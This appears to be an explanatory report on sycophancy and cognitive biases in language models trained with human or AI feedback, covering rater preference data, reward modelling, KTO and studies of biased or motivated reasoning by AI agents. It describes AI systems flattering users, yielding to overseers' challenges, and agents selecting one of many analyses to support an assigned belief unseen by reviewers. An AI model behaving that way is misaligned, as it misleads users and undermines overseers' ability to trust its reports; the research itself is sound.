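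Newer evidence suggests raters' preference for agreement is weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. An AI grader scored each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user's claim. In a separate check of whether answers agreed inappropriately, the grader matched the majority of human judges on 92 per cent of 299 examples. The table compares the preferred and rejected answers.

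| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Agreed less | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Some of this preference is harmless, because a model should agree with a user who is right, and the gap was often largest when the user was right. The preference is more worrying when users make invalid claims about morals or relationships. For those claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Developers may therefore be able to reduce sycophancy by changing who rates the answers and what instructions the raters get.

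Better raters wouldn't remove all sycophancy, because what a model reads after training can also increase it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Companies also have a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the AI again.

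Sycophancy can also weaken human oversight. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may treat any challenge as a sign that it was wrong. An overseer who questions a correct answer could then make the result worse.

### How developers turn choices into scores

To train a reward model, developers need an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they value. The usual one is that people tend to choose the better option but make random mistakes. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its utility), so with two options

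P(A) = exp(βu_A) / (exp(βu_A) + exp(βu_B))

where β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. Suppose a rater gives an accurate answer a utility of 2 and a vague one a utility of 1. If β is 0, she guesses and chooses the accurate answer half the time. If β is 1, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and if β is 3, 95 per cent.

Developers infer utilities from raters' choices. If raters choose the accurate answer 73 per cent of the time and β is 1, its utility must be 1 higher than the other answer's. If β were 0.5, it would be 2 higher, but the ranking would stay the same.

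However, the formula treats every mistake as random. If tired raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 73 per cent of the time, the formula gives length the same advantage as it gave accuracy. Collecting more ratings from equally tired people makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

Training can then magnify a small advantage. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(k × the difference in reward), where k is larger the harder developers optimise. In HH-RLHF, leaving out ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 59 per cent of the time. With β at 1, that corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.35. If k were 5 (an invented figure), a model that originally agreed with users half the time would end up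 agreeing about 85 per cent of the time. Real training is less exact, and part of the 0.35 reflects appropriate agreement, so the example shows only how a weak preference could have a strong effect.

### Why choices can't separate wants from mistakes

A better formula would allow for systematic errors, but we can't tell from people's choices alone which choices are errors. Suppose a woman will pay up to £75 to insure a £500 phone that she has a 5 per cent chance of losing. Her expected loss is £25. She may know the odds and value peace of mind at £50. Or she may place no value on peace of mind and wrongly believe that the chance of loss is 15 per cent. Her limit would be £75 in either case. An AI assistant that buys things for her should pay up to £75 in the first case. In the second, it should tell her the real odds and pay no more than £25.

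Watching her insure something else would not be enough to settle the matter. For a £1,000 laptop with the same risk, she would pay up to £150 if she holds the mistaken belief, but only £100 if she is buying £50 worth of peace of mind. Yet if she pays £150, she may instead worry twice as much about something twice as valuable, and an observer can rule that out only by assuming something about how her worry grows. Asking her would help, provided she knows her own beliefs and reports them accurately.

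*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer who knows her behaviour π looks for a pair that satisfies p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any R, at least one planner fits, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever she wants. So even someone who knew what she would do in every situation could not rule out any set of wants.

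Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, because three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit:

- She wants nothing and would behave this way regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of what she does and gets every choice wrong.

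An observer can reverse both parts of a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour, what she wants and how well she reasons, without making it much more complicated. A woman who buys insurance may like being insured and reason fairly well, or she may hate being insured and reason as badly as possible.

An explanation is simple here if a short program in a reasonable programming language can describe it. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, plausibly but without proof, that any realistic account of a person is more complicated than the absurd ones. A realistic account would have to specify, for instance, why an anchor affects what she pays for chocolate more than what she pays for wine.

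They don't conclude that the task is hopeless, but an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people probably want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and observation can't supply these. People make such assumptions constantly, which is why nobody seriously thinks the woman hates insurance. The practical difficulty is choosing between two sensible explanations, such as the two for her £75.

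According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an observer can work out what a person wants if she is fully rational and the observer can design a series of tasks for her. Researchers can relax some of the assumptions about her rationality, though not all. A known bias can even help the observer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she values more. An observer who already knows she is an optimist can therefore infer her preference from her choice.

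### Can developers learn the biases from data?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe two ways researchers have tried to learn people's biases. Evans and colleagues chose particular biases in advance, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated them together with people's preferences. Others have tried to learn the whole planner, either from tasks where researchers already know what the person wants or by assuming that she is close to noisily rational. Shah and colleagues consider learning a model of the relevant biases an ambitious approach, and cite *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) for it.

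A modest version of this correction seems practical for raters. A developer could show them pairs of answers with the same content, one padded with extra words, and measure how often they choose the padded one. It could then subtract that preference from the reward. The correction explicitly assumes that padding adds no value, which is a normative judgement, and it would remove only the biases someone had thought to test. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is unrealistic to expect any model of human behaviour to be completely free of error.

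### What does Kahneman-Tversky Optimization borrow?

Most developers who think about raters' biases want to remove them. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, proposed in *KTO* (2024), instead builds part of prospect theory into training. Raters don't compare answers but mark each one as desirable or undesirable. For each answer, the method calculates r, which *MR-Align* (2025) defines as the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. *SLIME* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

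loss for a desirable answer = λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

loss for an undesirable answer = λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀))

Here z₀ is the reference point, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how steep the curve is. The weights λ_D and λ_U determine how much each kind of answer counts.

If β and both weights are 1, a desirable answer at the reference point has a loss of 0.50. Raising r by 1 reduces the loss to 0.27, but raising r from 2 to 3 above the reference point reduces it only from 0.12 to 0.05. The curve flattens in both directions, as prospect theory's value curve does, and a higher weight on undesirable answers would resemble loss aversion. Nothing in the formula corresponds to the extra weight people give to small probabilities.

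*KTO* reports that its method did as well as or better than methods that use pairs, and suggests that methods of this kind work partly because they reflect human biases. The results are only weak evidence for this explanation. An S-shaped curve limits the influence of any single answer, which would help with mislabelled data even if people had no biases. Engineers can also set the weights to compensate for having few desirable examples, without measuring how much anybody dislikes losses. The "gains" are changes in a model's probabilities, which raters never see. A better test would measure loss aversion in different groups of raters and check whether the best weights differ in the same way.

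### Do trained models show the classic effects?

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on classic psychology questions. Some questions tested preferences, such as whether a model takes a sure gain but gambles to avoid a sure loss, as most people do, even when the final sums are the same. Others tested beliefs, such as judgements of probability, and had correct answers.

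Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 2 matched the typical human answer on one of six questions, Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four. On questions about beliefs, larger and newer models were more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

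Bini and colleagues suspect that RLHF made the preferences more human-like and that extra data and computing power improved the beliefs, but they did not test either idea. The Claude trend depends on only six questions, and all these models are now several generations old.

*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) came closer to finding a cause. The researchers studied omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than similar harm caused by doing nothing. In moral dilemmas, models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change when the question was reworded. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning, and traced these biases to the fine-tuning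 that turns a language model into a chatbot. Training can therefore strengthen a human bias or create one that people don't have.

Anchoring appears even in very small models. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six of them: Llama-2-7B, Phi-2, Gemma-2B, GPT-2, Falcon-RW-1B and GPT-Neo-125M. It measured the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0 to 100 per cent after a low or a high number. The high number usually raised the average answer, though the size of the increase varied widely between models. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the result shows that anchoring can occur without much capability, but it doesn't show how strongly anchoring affects today's systems.

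The order of the options can strongly affect which one a model chooses. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. When the models compared two items, their choice depended on the order in 30, 56 and 66 per cent of cases respectively. On multiple-choice opinion questions, all three chose the first option more than three-quarters of the time, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance.

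### Same data, different labels

Newer models can still reach different conclusions from identical numbers when the topic changes. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash invented medical records in which an exposure raised the risk of throat cancer. Yang labelled the exposure as alcohol, an unnamed "X" or COVID-19 vaccination. In every run about alcohol, GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure caused cancer, but it did so in only 12 per cent of runs about vaccination. Claude and Gemini shifted in the same direction. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict stayed the same in this task but shifted in a similar one about election fraud in the United States and Venezuela.

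Yang calls this a framing effect, but it doesn't meet the strict definition, because "alcohol" and "vaccination" convey different information. Alcohol is a known cause of throat cancer, so a careful human analyst would also want stronger evidence before blaming a vaccine. Some of the shift may be a sensible use of background knowledge.

The agents' choice of method is harder to defend. Adjusting for medical visits and medication that came after the exposure hid part of the real harm. Claude Opus 4.8 based its answer on that flawed analysis in 66 per cent of vaccination runs and 6 per cent of alcohol runs. Yang also built data with no real harm, in which the same adjustment made the exposure look dangerous. With these data, GLM-5.2 relied on the adjustment in 20 per cent of alcohol runs and no vaccination runs. This looks like motivated reasoning, in which an analyst selects evidence to suit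 a conclusion. But Claude never relied on the adjustment when there was no real harm, and Yang describes the evidence as only suggestive.

Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between alcohol and vaccination. It fell from 88 to 54 percentage points when Yang told GLM-5.2 which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure.

Two other studies gave AI agents a belief and asked them whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 each fit 100 statistical models and report one. The gap between the results of agents with pro- and anti-immigration beliefs was 72 per cent as large as the gap between those of human researchers with opposing views.

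Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found no such shift with Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT 5.5). An assigned belief changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. An explicit instruction to look for supporting results raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts that favoured the hypothesis from 10 to 90 per cent, while its estimates stayed almost the same.

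The different reporting rules may explain the conflict. Miao and colleagues made each agent choose one result after seeing 100, which gave the assigned belief more influence. The opposing groups were almost identical after the first round of modelling and diverged later. The two teams also used different models, so this explanation needs a direct test. Since the researchers supplied the beliefs, neither study shows that models hold the political views of their trainers.

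### Is "bias" the right word?

If a cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard, an AI model can have one. But that definition doesn't specify a cause, and similar answers from people and models may have quite different causes.

A model may be repeating answers it remembers, since the most famous problems and their usual answers appear in many articles that may have been in its training data. Valencia-Clavijo therefore left the question about African countries in the United Nations out of his totals and used other questions and numbers. Memory could also explain both of Bini and colleagues' trends. Articles about preference questions report what most people chose, while textbooks print the correct answers to probability questions. If larger models remember more of both, they would seem more human in their preferences and more rational in their beliefs.

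A model's answers also depend on the prompt. Bini and colleagues made models somewhat more rational by telling them to think like a rational investor who follows expected utility. Huang and colleagues found that prompts designed to reduce bias greatly weakened models' preference for the first option but made judgement errors slightly worse. A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a company that changes its prompt needs to repeat the test.

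Even a reliable effect may have a different cause in a machine than in a person. A person who starts from a number on a wheel may adjust too little because adjusting takes effort. A language model predicts text, and in most text a number shortly before a question is relevant to the answer, so the number may shift the model's prediction. Valencia-Clavijo points out that similar behaviour doesn't show that models share the human mechanism.

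The right remedy for a bias depends on its cause. Rest may help a tired rater but can't help a model. Huang and colleagues altered the model's internal signals as it ran, which nobody can do to a rater, and reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent. For one type of bias, the same treatment lowered Qwen's scores on tests of its other abilities by up to 19 percentage points.

### What changes when an AI reviews instead of a person?

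AI models increasingly do the work of human reviewers. They score answers during training, and a classifier now checks commands in Claude Code. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* presents its analysis as support for using feedback from explicit rules or other models, on the grounds that this feedback avoids inheriting human raters' biases.

An AI judge is supposed to remove flattery, but people still have to write its instructions, and a well-meant instruction can bring the flattery back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an AI judge. When the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so ordinary instructions might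 do less harm.

The quirks of a thousand human raters partly cancel out, but a single AI reviewer that favours whichever answer comes first repeats that error across all the pairs it judges. A developer can detect this particular bias by showing each pair in both orders and accepting only consistent verdicts. With a judge like Llama-3.3-70B in Huang and colleagues' test, that would double the computation and leave 56 per cent of the pairs undecided.

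Human and AI reviewers miss some of the same problems. In Miao and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of the agents' reports. When panels of three human experts reviewed a sample of 40 reports, a majority of the panel cleared 78 per cent of them. Many of the reports contradicted one another, but each described a defensible method. The reviewers couldn't see that the agent had tried 100 models and picked one. To find that out, they would have needed the full record of the analysis.

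Pairing a person with an AI critic doesn't necessarily improve the result. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a study in which an AI critic outperformed individual people, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

AI reviewers have the practical advantage of being cheap to test. A developer can submit thousands of paired cases that differ only in the order of the answers, their length or the user's opinion, and count how often the verdict changes. The developer can repeat the tests whenever it updates the model or rewrites the instructions, whereas human raters would get tired or start to recognise the pairs.
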